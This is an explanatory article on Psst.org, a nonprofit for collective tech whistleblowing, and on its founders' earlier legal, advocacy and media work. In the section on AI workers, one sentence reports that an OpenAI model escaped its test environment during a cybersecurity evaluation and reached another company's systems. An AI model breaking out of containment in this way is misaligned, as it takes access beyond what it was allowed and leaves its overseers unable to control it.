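# Psst.org: its founding in 2024 and the earlier work of Jennifer Gibson and Amber Scorah

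## What is Psst.org, and what problem was it founded to solve?

Psst.org, or Psst, is a nonprofit that helps people who work in technology companies and government disclose information of public interest, as a group where possible. Jennifer Gibson, a human-rights lawyer, Amber Scorah, an author who had helped run the storytelling platform Lioness, and Rebecca Petras, a former journalist who had headed operations at the whistleblower support group The Signals Network, founded it in September 2024. Psst charges its clients nothing. AIWI, an organization for AI whistleblowers, has two directory entries on Psst. *Psst* lists its fields as tech and government and its jurisdictions as the US and UK, and describes it as a poor fit for cases involving classified information or individual labor disputes. *Psst.org* lists its legal and financial support as open to current and former tech insiders worldwide.

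A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or a public danger to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. Retaliation is punishment by the employer or the state for doing so, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution. Many would-be whistleblowers have also signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a worker to reveal specified information. Talking to a lawyer does not breach an NDA, as the Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with Lawyers* points out, and legal privilege protects confidential communication between lawyer and client from forced disclosure.

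Psst's lawyers work for free, although Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reported that some lawyers in its wider network work on contingency, collecting a fee only if the worker sues and wins money. *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, her page on the open-source tip line Hush Line, includes a warning that workers who go to journalists first can lose legal protection in some US cases.

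Psst is wary of the word "whistleblower". Psst's *About US* describes its mission as a service that "helps people bring forward public interest information" "without having to go full 'whistleblower'". The information can be something small, such as one line of code that looks wrong or the existence of a secret department. A worker can leave it in the Psst Safe, an encrypted online deposit box, and ask the lawyers to do nothing until someone else reports a similar concern.

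### The founders' diagnosis

Psst's founders start from the premise that any one employee now sees little. In January 2022 Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, took two suitcases of hard drives, phones and documents to a Geneva hotel room and gave a Guardian reporter more than 100,000 records. MacGann, who has since joined Psst's board, doubts that anyone could do this today, given how closely employers watch their staff. He said this in a webinar covered in *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Gibson attributes the change to tech companies drawing the wrong lesson from Frances Haugen, who left Facebook with thousands of pages of internal documents. She says they locked down their information and increased surveillance. The people who then came to her for help "had important information, but not enough to risk everything",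 she told GIJN.

Someone with only a fragment also faces what Gibson calls the first-mover problem, in which several insiders share a concern but none speaks because each fears being the first. Whoever goes first risks dismissal or a lawsuit without knowing whether anyone will back them up. Because they all hide their worry, each may assume that the others aren't concerned. Gibson told TIME that a tech worker who is uneasy about the company probably has colleagues who feel the same, "but nobody wants to be first". MacGann, a senior executive with 100,000 records, has admitted that he waited many months for worried colleagues at Uber to step forward before he did, and an engineer with one odd memo has even more reason to wait.

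Insiders who do speak may still fail to find each other, because the journalists they speak to work separately. Gibson gave an example from Meta during the war in Gaza in *Whisper Networking* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. She said three people inside the company each had "a piece of the puzzle" about how it was moderating posts. Two were working with different journalists and the third with a civil society group, and "the story never came out," she said.

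This account comes only from Gibson. She named none of the three people and did not describe their evidence, so an outsider can't tell whether the pieces together would have made a publishable story. If her account is right, the case shows that courage isn't enough, since three people took the risk and the public learned nothing from it. It isn't really an example of the first-mover problem, because all three had already gone to someone.

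Petras makes a more general argument about the supply of disclosures. The usual way to support whistleblowers is to find the few people willing to come forward and look after them well. But companies have many secrets, and Petras told CJR that the public will not get enough information to hold them accountable "on the backs of a handful of whistleblowers". On this view, better care for each whistleblower is worthwhile, but few people will be willing to wreck their careers, so getting more disclosures requires making disclosure less damaging to the people who come forward.

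This is the reasoning behind collective whistleblowing, in which several insiders pool what they know, disclose it together and share the risk. Psst was meant to be the place where they could combine their information. "They need that collectiveness, but that requires a centralization of information," Gibson said.

Early figures suggest that some workers had concerns and wanted somewhere to take them. Gibson told GIJN that Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions from 55 people to a beta version of the Safe. There is less evidence for the collective part of the idea. Most people who used the Safe asked to speak to a lawyer right away instead of waiting for a colleague to come forward, and Gibson reported only that the system had found at least one match. One early client, the former WhatsApp security chief Attaullah Baig, sued Meta in his own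 name over security flaws that he alleges it ignored, and Psst helped him find an employment lawyer. So far, the evidence fits a free legal service for worried tech workers at least as well as it fits the theory about fragments.

### Why AI workers are a hard case

Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that someone broke the law. Much of what worries people at AI companies breaks no law, because legislators have written few rules for the technology and most existing laws predate it. Psst says in AIWI's directory that its lawyers often handle concerns about things that are perhaps not illegal but that the public or a regulator should know about, and that in AI "almost everything falls into this category".

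*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an employee had seen this coming and warned a government body beforehand, it is unclear whether any US law would have protected them. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when they come from government employees. Private-sector protections generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and do not obviously cover a prediction that a model might escape its test environment.

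Workers can also have a financial reason to stay silent. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few workers could afford to take that risk, and most would not get the publicity his case depended on. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help. Psst opened three months later.

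The law has changed only a little since then. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2026, the US still had no federal whistleblower statute specifically for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties had introduced one, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would protect warnings of substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the Act in October. California's SB 53 covers safety warnings only about "catastrophic" risks, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed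 who qualifies. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act, which again ties protection to a breach of the rules.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that Grassley's bill, the strongest of these proposals, already does most of what such a law should do, but that it might not cover the outside evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. An evaluator may well be the first to see a dangerous result, and getting legal advice before speaking matters more for them than it would under a clear statute.

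### What a group changes

Gibson says that in her years of practice, whistleblowers who came forward as a group tended to fare better than those who did so alone. This is a practitioner's impression, and it could be misleading because groups may form more easily where the wrongdoing is widespread and the evidence is good. Their members would then have done better anyway. But the mechanisms she describes are plausible, and each can be checked.

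One advantage of disclosing as a group is that the employer can't tell whom to punish. In an early Psst case, a group of former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while also promoting AI as a way to decarbonize the economy. Microsoft could not immediately identify the source, Gibson told TIME, "so they can't go after one individual". But AIWI credits one named former employee, Holly Alpine, and GIJN also refers to a single Microsoft whistleblower. These accounts are compatible if one member of the group chose to go public, but in that case the group concealed only the other members' identities. The members had also already left Microsoft, so it could no longer fire them. Protecting a current employee on a team of four would be harder.

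Groups also give their members someone to talk to. Former colleagues often cut off a person who speaks out, and Jones cites Dutch research that found most whistleblowers suffer severe anxiety, depression or other mental health problems. A 2013 study co-authored by Wharton professor Samir Nurmohamed offers some independent support for the idea that peers matter. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, the study found that ethical leaders and co-workers strongly influenced whether people reported wrongdoing internally. This supports Psst's model only indirectly, because those co-workers knew each other and the reports stayed inside the company, whereas Psst hopes to introduce strangers who may go to the press.

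Connecting employees can also give a fuller picture of a problem, which is the advantage that best fits the founders' diagnosis. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the Boeing factory that built the 737 MAX, believes that if he had been able to connect with other employees, a more complete account of the problems might have come out earlier and saved lives. Trapp quotes him in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, an article on a Harvard lab's technical work with Psst. Pierson sits on Psst's board and is describing something that did not happen, so his statement is more an endorsement of the idea than evidence that it works. Still, a regulator would plausibly find it harder to dismiss several employees who independently describe parts of the same failure.

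TIME noted that insiders who meet through Psst can still face retaliation once they speak out, and that legal privilege only helps against opponents who respect legal norms. Retaliation can also be hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the dismissal had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Colleagues with the same concerns might help establish a pattern in a case like this, but doing so would expose them to retaliation too.

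Pooling has drawbacks too. Each additional member of a group is another person who might talk or whom the employer might identify. Waiting for a match takes time, during which the harm may continue, and a sole witness could wait forever. To address this, Psst lets people speak to a lawyer immediately if they prefer. That is sensible, but a sole witness still gets little from the collective part of the model.

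Another objection is that companies should be able to resolve many of these concerns internally. Jones argues that they need robust internal channels so they can deal with a concern before the employee becomes a whistleblower. Many tech firms already run anonymous tip lines, but it is less clear whether employees feel that anyone acts on their complaints. When GIJN tried Psst's deposit process, it found that Psst advises workers to consider avoiding HR hotlines. Both positions can be right, depending on what management knows. If a product has a fault that executives would want to fix, telling them is faster than waiting for a match and may put nobody's job at risk. But the Microsoft employees objected to business that the company was actively seeking, so a tip line would have sent their complaint to the people who wanted the contracts.

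## What had Jennifer Gibson done before Psst?

Gibson spent ten years working for the families of drone-strike victims before she took her first job in whistleblower protection, in 2022. *Democracy does not work on a 'trust me' basis* (2020), a profile by Gates Cambridge, the scholarship program that sent her to Cambridge, gives the fullest account of how she came to work for those families. She arrived in 2001 and took an MPhil in international relations. She then monitored girls' education projects in Africa for the charity Camfed, and later, at Save the Children UK, led the design of a large study of how cash payments affect children. *Jennifer Gibson*, a staff biography by her next employer, Reprieve, adds that she worked at the Special Court for Sierra Leone in The Hague on the trial of Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president. Neither account dates that job or describes her part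 in the trial.

Gibson's aid work made her wonder whether programs that got girls into school and taught them about their rights did more harm than good, because the girls had no way to enforce those rights if they met violence or bad teaching there. She went to Stanford Law School hoping to change the structures instead. In 2011, her last year, she joined a human rights clinic and began interviewing people who had lost relatives to US drone strikes.

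### Reprieve and the drone strikes

The clinic's work contributed to *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report by the Stanford and New York University law schools on the CIA's strikes in Pakistan. Gibson co-wrote it after spending weeks in the country and interviewing more than 60 people from North Waziristan, according to Gates Cambridge's *Drones create ‘world’s largest prison’* (2012). By then she was a staff attorney at Reprieve, a London legal charity that represents people facing abuses by governments.

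She later led Reprieve's team on extrajudicial killings, which are killings by a state without any court process. The team investigated strikes and raids in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Kenya, and took part in lawsuits in the US, the UK and Germany. In autumn 2013 Gibson brought three of the team's clients, a Pakistani father and his two children, to a congressional briefing in Washington. The children had survived a strike that killed their grandmother. Gibson, who also testified, said in Gates Cambridge's *Drones film is catalyst for broad campaign* (2014) that no victim of a covert US strike had spoken directly to Congress before. In December 2015 she gave evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry into Britain's use of drones for targeted killing.

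Much of the work involved establishing facts that governments kept secret. Reprieve calculated in 2014 that strikes aimed at 41 named people had killed 1,147 others, a figure that Common Dreams (2017) repeated. This is an advocacy group's estimate, and the 1,147 were not necessarily all civilians. Gibson also wrote about technology before she worked with tech employees. In a February 2021 article on kill lists and algorithms, which E-International Relations' *Author profile* summarizes, she argued that choosing targets from metadata raises enough legal doubt that an independent investigation should, at a minimum, follow each strike.

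Reprieve's lawsuits mostly failed. Its client Noor Khan asked the English courts to review the UK's sharing of location intelligence with the CIA. The Court of Appeal refused in January 2014 because any ruling would look like a condemnation of the US. Gibson told Gates Cambridge that in national security work, just getting a case into court "can often feel like a win".

### The bin Ali Jaber case

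Reprieve's longest fight of this kind began with a strike on Khashamir, a village in eastern Yemen, on August 29, 2012. Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam, had preached against al-Qaeda there a few days earlier. According to Reprieve's *Faisal bin Ali Jaber*, three strangers came looking for him, and he avoided them for hours because he thought they were al-Qaeda members. He finally agreed to meet them and took his relative Waleed, a local policeman, for protection. Four missiles killed all five men.

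Two days later, a top-secret US intelligence report noted "possible bystanders" among the dead and identified Salem and Waleed. The public learned of the report only in April 2015, when The Intercept published *Secret Details of Drone Strike Revealed*. The US never formally acknowledged the strike, although Yemeni officials gave the family roughly $100,000 in cash in 2014.

Faisal bin Ali Jaber, an engineer who was Salem's brother-in-law and Waleed's uncle, wanted a public apology. Reprieve took his case in 2013 and helped him travel to Washington that November, where officials offered condolences but no acknowledgment. In 2015 it helped him sue the US government. A court dismissed the suit in February 2016, and an appeals court held in June 2017 that the strike's legality was a political question that judges could not decide. One of the appeals judges, Janice Rogers Brown, agreed with the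 result but called congressional oversight of the drone program "a joke".

By then Reprieve and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal nonprofit in Berlin, had also taken the case to Germany. Kat Craig, then Reprieve's legal director, told The Intercept that Reprieve went after "the soft underbelly of Europe and U.S. allies" because US courts were so difficult.

The German link was Ramstein, a US air base in Rhineland-Palatinate. Talmon (2021) explains in *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* that the pilots sit in the US and the drones usually take off from Djibouti. The control signal travels by fiber-optic cable from the US to Ramstein, where a satellite relay station passes it on to the drone, because the Earth's curvature rules out a direct link. The German government answered that nobody had proved Ramstein's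 role, and that the family wanted Germany to act as a "global public prosecutor" toward other states.

On October 15, 2014, Faisal and two relatives asked the Cologne Administrative Court to make the government stop the US from using Ramstein for lethal strikes in Yemen. They argued that the right to life in Article 2(2) of the German constitution obliges Germany to protect even foreigners abroad if the threat to them runs through German territory.

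The Cologne court dismissed the claim on May 27, 2015. It considered only whether the government was reasonable in seeing no breach of international law, and decided that it was. It did not examine the strikes in detail.

The Higher Administrative Court in Münster did examine the strikes, and on March 19, 2019, it partly reversed that decision. It found strong indications that some US strikes in Yemen broke international law. The judges were mainly concerned that the US treated its fight against al-Qaeda and associated groups as a single worldwide war. That made it unclear whether the US was attacking only people with a fighting role in the actual conflict in Yemen, as the law requires. The court ordered the German government to take appropriate measures to ensure the US used Ramstein lawfully.

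Gibson, whom Reprieve named as Faisal's lawyer, called this "a ground breaking result" in Reprieve's *UK ‘on notice’ after court rules Germany failed in duty to protect* (2019). The judges refused to order a ban, because drone strikes in a real armed conflict can be lawful. The ruling was narrower than some accounts of it, such as the Gates Cambridge profile, which says the court ruled that US strikes in Yemen were illegal and that Germany was complicit.

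The Federal Administrative Court overturned the win 20 months later, on November 25, 2020. It agreed that Germany could owe a duty to foreigners abroad, but it required a general pattern of actual violations, whereas the Münster court had relied on strong indications. It added that the German government had done enough in any case by consulting the US and obtaining assurances. Talmon thinks these requirements made it practically impossible to win such a case, and the court conceded that US agencies were very unlikely to provide the necessary information.

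Two of the family, Ahmed and Khalid bin Ali Jaber, took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court in March 2021. Reprieve's *Yemeni drone strike victims take their case to Germany’s highest court* (2021) again quotes Gibson in support. The court dismissed their complaint on July 15, 2025. JURIST's *Germany top court dismisses case challenging US use of air base* (2025) explains that the judges accepted that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights in cases involving other countries. This becomes a concrete duty only if there is a "sufficient connection to German state power" and a "serious risk of a systematic violation" of the relevant international law. The family's case did not meet that standard.

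The family lost the case almost 11 years after filing it. The plaintiffs called the ruling "dangerous and disturbing" in ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025). Andreas Schüller of ECCHR was more hopeful, because the highest court had confirmed that judges can review such cases, though it set strict requirements.

Gibson's contribution to this is hard to determine. She represented Faisal and spoke for Reprieve in 2019 and 2021, but Craig had spoken for Reprieve in 2015. ECCHR's *About our Palestine casework* credits Schüller and Sönke Hilbrans with accompanying the family's case for more than a decade. Gibson is a US lawyer, so others presumably argued the case before the German judges. She had also left Reprieve three years before the final ruling.

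The case helps explain her interest in whistleblowers. The US never admitted the strike, and some of the best evidence that it knew it had killed two civilians came from a leaked document.

### The Signals Network

In June 2022 Gibson moved to The Signals Network, a US nonprofit that journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers had founded in 2017. Golden (2022), in *Whistleblower Protection Program New Legal Director*, announced her as the first legal director of its protection program. Gibson said in the announcement that whistleblowers had been crucial to her work over the previous decade. They had disclosed information, and some had held private "reconciliation meetings" with her clients.

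The program supports selected people who have given public-interest information to the press. According to The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers*, it helps them find outside lawyers, pays for counseling, arranges digital and physical security, handles their dealings with the media and makes grants for legal and medical bills. Psst's press release, *Tech Whistleblower Support Organization Psst.org Appoints Jennifer Gibson as Executive Director* (2026), credits Gibson with designing and leading the program. Golden's announcement suggests her role was smaller, since the network's director, Delphine Halgand-Mishra, had created the program five years earlier and hired Gibson to "oversee and grow" it.

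Daniel Motaung's case was already under way when she arrived. Motaung, a South African, earned about $2 an hour moderating Facebook content in Kenya for the outsourcing company Sama. The job involved watching videos of beheadings and abuse, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2019 he tried to organize more than 100 colleagues to demand better conditions, and Sama fired him. According to The Signals Network's *Impact*, the group's legal support allowed him to take his story safely to TIME, which published it in February 2022. Gibson joined four months later, so others must have handled that stage.

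TIME credits Gibson with work on Motaung's legal and psychological support, which he continued to need. In late June 2022, around the time she started, lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked a Kenyan court for a gag order against him. The judge declined to impose one immediately, and more than 80 human rights groups and individuals called on Facebook to drop the attempt, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Human rights groups call on Facebook to drop racist attempt to silence*. By then Motaung was suing both companies, alleging human trafficking and union-busting. Another nonprofit, Foxglove, ran that lawsuit, while The Signals Network focused on Motaung himself and his campaign for reform, supporting him as he met British members of parliament and spoke at a UNESCO conference in Paris.

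Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, identified himself as the source of the Uber Files days after newspapers published them in July 2022. The European Parliament invited him to testify that October but put him on the same panel as Uber's head of EU public policy, and he threatened to withdraw. The Signals Network wrote to the committee that the arrangement would expose him to further legal risk and "additional, unnecessary, trauma", and the organizers moved the two speakers to separate panels, as reported in ICIJ's *‘We co-opted democracy,’ Uber Files whistleblower tells European Parliament*. Psst's press release lists MacGann among the people Gibson supported in this job, though ICIJ does not name the letter's author.

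Both men have praised the support they received. The Signals Network's *5 takeaways from our whistleblower event at Frontline Club* describes an October 2023 event in London where MacGann said he did not know how he would have survived without it. Motaung said he had no idea such help existed when he decided to speak. Both were clients speaking at an event their supporter co-organized, but the letter to the European Parliament had a visible result.

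Such intensive help reaches few people. Halgand-Mishra (2025) put the network's annual budget at about $1 million and reported that it received 151 requests for support and supported 40 whistleblowers in 2024. This limit underlies Petras's argument about relying on a handful of whistleblowers.

Gibson was still legal director in February 2024. The Signals Network's *October 2024* (2024) introduced a new director for the protection program, a month after Psst's founding.

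### Her views on protecting sources

Gibson's clearest public statement from this period is about Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US tax authority, the IRS. He leaked the tax returns of about 7,600 people, including Donald Trump, to the New York Times and ProPublica, and was sentenced to five years in prison, the maximum. In *The IRS leak proved the rich are skirting taxes*, published in February 2024, Gibson accepted that Littlejohn had broken the law but rejected the judge's description of the leak as an attack on constitutional democracy.

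She was mostly concerned about future sources. Someone who has seen wrongdoing, she wrote, is now asking whether it is "worth five years in prison". Every day she took calls from people facing that kind of choice, including tech workers who had seen their companies' practices harm children. She urged the Senate to pass the PRESS Act, which would protect journalists from having to reveal their sources, but she considered it only a start. She also wanted a law like the EU's that protects whistleblowers who go to the press. She was right that the PRESS Act would not be enough, because protecting reporters does little for a source whom prosecutors have already found.

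She wrote much less about the thousands of people whose private records Littlejohn took, though she did ask how a contractor could access them. A reader could agree that press sources need more protection and still think this leak was too broad to deserve it.

Drawing on her decade around national-security whistleblowers, Gibson told TIME in January 2025 that organizations like hers had used the disclosures to seek accountability, but "we as civil society failed to really protect the whistleblowers who came forward". Many went to jail with little media attention, she said. This is close to her earlier doubt about aid work, that it is wrong to encourage people to use a right when nothing backs it up.

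This is her judgment from experience, and she gave TIME no count of cases. She also did not explain what protection could have kept people out of prison once they had broken secrecy laws. Psst hasn't solved that problem either. It is poorly suited to classified cases, so it would exclude many of the whistleblowers she was talking about.

Gibson's belief that whistleblowers fare better in groups also comes from experience, but the cases of MacGann and Motaung test it only weakly. MacGann leaked alone. Motaung tried to act with his colleagues, and Sama fired him for it, but he organized them openly, without the anonymity that Psst would later offer.

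## What had Amber Scorah done before Psst?

Amber Scorah came to whistleblowing through writing about her own life. She published an essay and then a memoir about leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses, and campaigned for paid parental leave. Around 2020 she became a partner in Lioness, a company that helped workers take their stories to the press.

### Her writing and the parental-leave campaign

Scorah grew up as a Jehovah's Witness in Vancouver and became a full-time missionary when she finished high school. In *Leaving the Witness*, a 2013 essay for The Believer magazine, she describes moving to Shanghai to preach, which is illegal in China. She told people she was an English teacher, met Bible students in a different café each week and taped gift wrap over her religious books. When she explained Armageddon to Chinese friends in a new language, she heard how it sounded and began to doubt it.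 Two elders later questioned her at a Starbucks about what she had told a former student, and she lost the community she had belonged to for thirty years.

Viking published her memoir, also called *Leaving the Witness*, in 2019. *Starting Over*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, criticized her for dismissing the religion as a cult too quickly and not acknowledging what members gain from a close-knit group. *A narrative movement challenging the status quo*, a page from Parallel Story, a nonprofit she founded later, introduces her as a whistleblower herself. That is a loose use of the word, since her essay is mostly about how she stopped believing, and Witnesses preach much of the doctrine in it from door to door.

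In November 2015 the New York Times parenting blog, Motherlode, ran Scorah's article about the death of her infant son on his first day in daycare. She had wanted a longer leave but could not quit because her job provided the family's health insurance, according to The New Republic's *My Infant Died in the Care of a Stranger*. The Motherlode article brought national attention to her parental leave campaign, which had begun slightly earlier. On November 4, DNAinfo (2015) reported on a website that helped visitors write to their representatives and presidential candidates about parental leave.

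Soon afterwards, in late December 2015, New York City Mayor Bill de Blasio announced six weeks of fully paid parental leave for 20,000 non-union city employees, and he signed the order on January 7, 2016. Scorah called the plan a "commendable step" in comments that Common Dreams (2015) reported, but thought it covered too few people for too short a time. New York State then passed a paid family leave law for workers generally, which The Century Foundation, a think tank, described as the strongest yet.

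Psst credits Scorah's writing and activism with having "changed laws", and Parallel Story makes the same claim. Scorah was more careful in Brooklyn Magazine's *Brooklyn 100 Influencer*. She said that both policies came after her article, and she named several groups that had been working on the issue for years. De Blasio explained his decision by recalling how soon his wife had to return to work after their daughter's birth. At the signing he thanked many officials, but not Scorah, according to the transcript in the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor de Blasio Signs Paid Parental Leave Personnel Order for NYC Workers* (2016). Demos, another think tank, linked the governor's plan to momentum from the mayor's. Her article may well have added pressure, but the timing alone can't show that it changed either policy. Only the state measure was a law, since the mayor acted through a personnel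 order.

With Ali Dodd, a Republican mother from Oklahoma, Scorah also petitioned 2016 presidential candidates Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump to act on paid leave in their first 100 days in office. Zimmer reported in *Mom Whose Baby Died in SoHo Day Care To Push Trump, Clinton* (2016) that the petition had more than 134,000 signatures that August, and Scorah later put the total at 165,000. She told Brooklyn Magazine that the Clinton campaign committed to its leave plan and that Trump announced a maternity policy shortly afterwards. Clinton had already backed 12 weeks of leave in May, so at most the petition influenced Trump, whose daughter Ivanka had seemed to argue for paid leave at the Republican convention.

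### How Lioness worked

Ariella Steinhorn, who ran Lioness, had worked in public relations at Uber. In 2018 she co-founded Simone, an organization that connected mistreated workers with employment lawyers. She watched hundreds of these workers sign NDAs that kept them from telling their stories. Companies had teams to pitch their side to reporters, and Steinhorn wrote in *How I Started A Media Relations And Storytelling Company* (2021) that she wanted individuals to have the same help.

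Most workers first contacted Lioness through encrypted messages on ProtonMail or Signal. According to American University's *Never Cease, Never Desist*, a profile in Steinhorn's alumni magazine, Lioness checked each account and looked for corroboration. It put workers who had signed NDAs in touch with employment lawyers, who could tell them what the agreements covered. It then introduced workers to a reporter or helped place an opinion piece under their name. Steinhorn called trust her "product", because journalists had to believe that she would not send them someone whose story would prove unreliable.

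Lioness later also began publishing first-person essays on its own site, after fact-checking and a legal review. It lists therapists and digital-security advisers among the people who help its sources. In September 2021 it published an anonymous woman's allegations against a well-known New Age teacher. Steinhorn and Scorah turned a page of the woman's 1998 diary into an NFT, a unique digital token recorded on a blockchain, to raise money for a legal fund to protect her, Lioness and future whistleblowers.

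Lioness charged workers nothing and earned its money from commercial public relations, mostly through monthly retainers. Its clients included childcare startups, electric-vehicle companies, employment law firms and political nonprofits. This meant it didn't have to depend on donors, but the income was unreliable. When the pandemic began, a few months after the launch, all but one of its clients pulled out. Selling reputation advice to companies while helping workers expose them also created an obvious potential conflict of interest. Steinhorn wrote that she had thought about when to turn down money, but she did not explain what Lioness would do if a worker complained about a paying client.

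A foundation that funds investigative journalism gave Lioness a grant to write a media guide for tech whistleblowers. The guide was probably *Bring Your Story to the Media*, which appeared in the Tech Worker Handbook in 2021. In it, Lioness advised workers to gather evidence before approaching a reporter, since publishers need proof of what they assert as fact. It also advised them to decide in advance how much to reveal, because a good interviewer will make them comfortable and they may then say too much. Scorah contributed a line about how a small story "can turn into a movement". She emphasizes her confidence in the press, while Gibson's Hush Line page includes a warning about journalists.

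### Was Scorah a co-founder?

Psst calls Scorah a co-founder of Lioness, but Lioness's 2021 media guide lists Steinhorn as "Founder + CEO" and Scorah as "Partner + President". American University's profile matches the guide. Steinhorn also wrote that she found her business partner on LinkedIn, which suggests that the idea for the company was Steinhorn's. Lioness's site now lists only Steinhorn.

Accounts also differ on when Lioness started. Steinhorn gave January 2020, while American University dates Lioness's work with sources to 2019. Both could be right, because she consulted on the side before the launch and said the business took 270 days to build, which would mean it began in spring 2019.

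Scorah probably joined Lioness early. The Parallel Story page credits her with four years of guiding whistleblowers, and she had founded Parallel Story, a nonprofit, by January 2024. Calling her a "co-founder" of Lioness is therefore generous but not absurd, though Steinhorn should get the credit for starting it.

### Articles on NDAs and whistleblowing

Lioness publicly argued that NDAs are weaker than they look. In Fortune, before Lioness was well known, Steinhorn and White (2020) pointed out that many women who broke their NDAs to accuse sexual harassers in 2018 were never sued. Suing them would probably have damaged the harassers' reputations further. White is an employment lawyer.

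Scorah and her partner developed the point in another Fortune article, *Laid-off workers are calling out their former employers on social media* (Steinhorn and Scorah, 2023). They were responding to a National Labor Relations Board ruling against non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. These clauses forbid departing workers to criticize the company, which can reclaim their severance pay if they do. Steinhorn and Scorah wrote that employers do not commonly sue over anonymous or group submissions to the media, but that fear of financial ruin keeps people quiet anyway. They described startup employees who had agreed to write anonymously about layoffs and were so frightened that they used alias email accounts to share fairly harmless information.

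This is close to the reasoning behind collective whistleblowing. If fear silences people more than lawsuits do, sharing the risk could help even if their legal position stays the same. But this reasoning is based on what the two had seen at Lioness, and employers might sue more often if more people spoke.

By January 2024 Scorah was running Parallel Story, which published first-person accounts and sought media coverage for them. That month she and Gordon Schnell, a whistleblower lawyer, wrote *In the age of unchecked billionaires and corporate bad behavior* for Fortune (Schnell and Scorah, 2024). They argued that whistleblowers are ordinary employees, such as a laboratory technician who saw her clinic diluting drugs. They also claimed that for virtually all whistleblowers "it is never about the money", though they mentioned a single award of $279 million from the US Securities and Exchange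 Commission. They may be right about most of their own clients. But the reward programs they recommend offer little to a tech worker whose concern involves no broken law, because those programs mainly cover reports of lawbreaking, such as fraud against the government or investors.

### The Blue Origin letter

Lioness's best-known publication was an open letter by 21 current and former employees of Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, published on September 30, 2021. Bezos had flown to space ten weeks earlier on New Shepard, the company's tourist rocket. The letter, *Bezos Wants to Create a Better Future in Space*, says that many of the employees had watched "with an overwhelming sense of unease". Only Alexandra Abrams, the former head of employee communications, gave her name. Lioness represented the group for free. Parallel Story includes Blue Origin among the companies whose whistleblowers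 Scorah worked with, but press coverage credits Lioness as a whole, so her own part in the letter is unclear.

Some of the allegations were about sexism, including that staff had repeatedly reported one senior executive for sexual harassment and that the company fired another only after he groped a subordinate. Others were about suppressing dissent. *FAA Concerned about Lack of Whistleblower Protections in Blue Origin Safety Investigation* (Popovich, 2021) includes extracts alleging that the chief executive, Bob Smith, had asked for a list of troublemakers, and that in 2019 the company wanted employees to sign contracts that barred them and their heirs from harming its "goodwill".

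The safety allegations were mostly about schedules and staffing. The authors claimed that leaders wanted to fly New Shepard more often than the staff could safely support. They wrote that in 2019 only a few engineers, working long hours, had operated and maintained one of its subsystems, and some of the authors thought this was too much work for a team twice the size. They compared this to the pressure to launch on schedule before the Challenger disaster. Many of them said they would not fly on a Blue Origin vehicle. Hinchliffe (2021), in *Open letter from ex-employees at Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin*, reported that they were nearly unanimous about this, which is stronger than the "many" in the letter.

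Blue Origin replied that it had no tolerance for harassment and ran a 24-hour anonymous hotline. Smith told staff that the New Shepard team had certified the rocket methodically and that anyone who claimed otherwise was "uninformed and simply incorrect". The company also announced that it had dismissed Abrams in 2019 after repeated warnings over export-control rules, although a letter it sent her that same week gave the reason as "poor performance". She denies receiving such warnings and believes she lost her job for objecting to the new contracts.

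Reporters checked some of this without naming anyone. Hinchliffe saw the full list of signatories and interviewed five of them. In the CNN Business article *FAA says lack of federal whistleblower protections is ‘enormous factor’*, Wattles confirmed that the group included senior engineers and managers, most of whom had spent at least two years at the company. CNN also obtained the resignation letter of a senior engineer who left in April 2020 because they believed a "schedule-biased" approach could not produce safe engineering. This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the signatories' letter as one fired employee's grudge, though it does not establish that the rocket was unsafe.

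The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates commercial launches, announced a review the day the letter appeared, according to DW's *Bezos' Blue Origin ethics in question as FAA investigates* (2021). Shepardson (2021) reported that the FAA closed the review on December 10 after finding "no specific safety issues".

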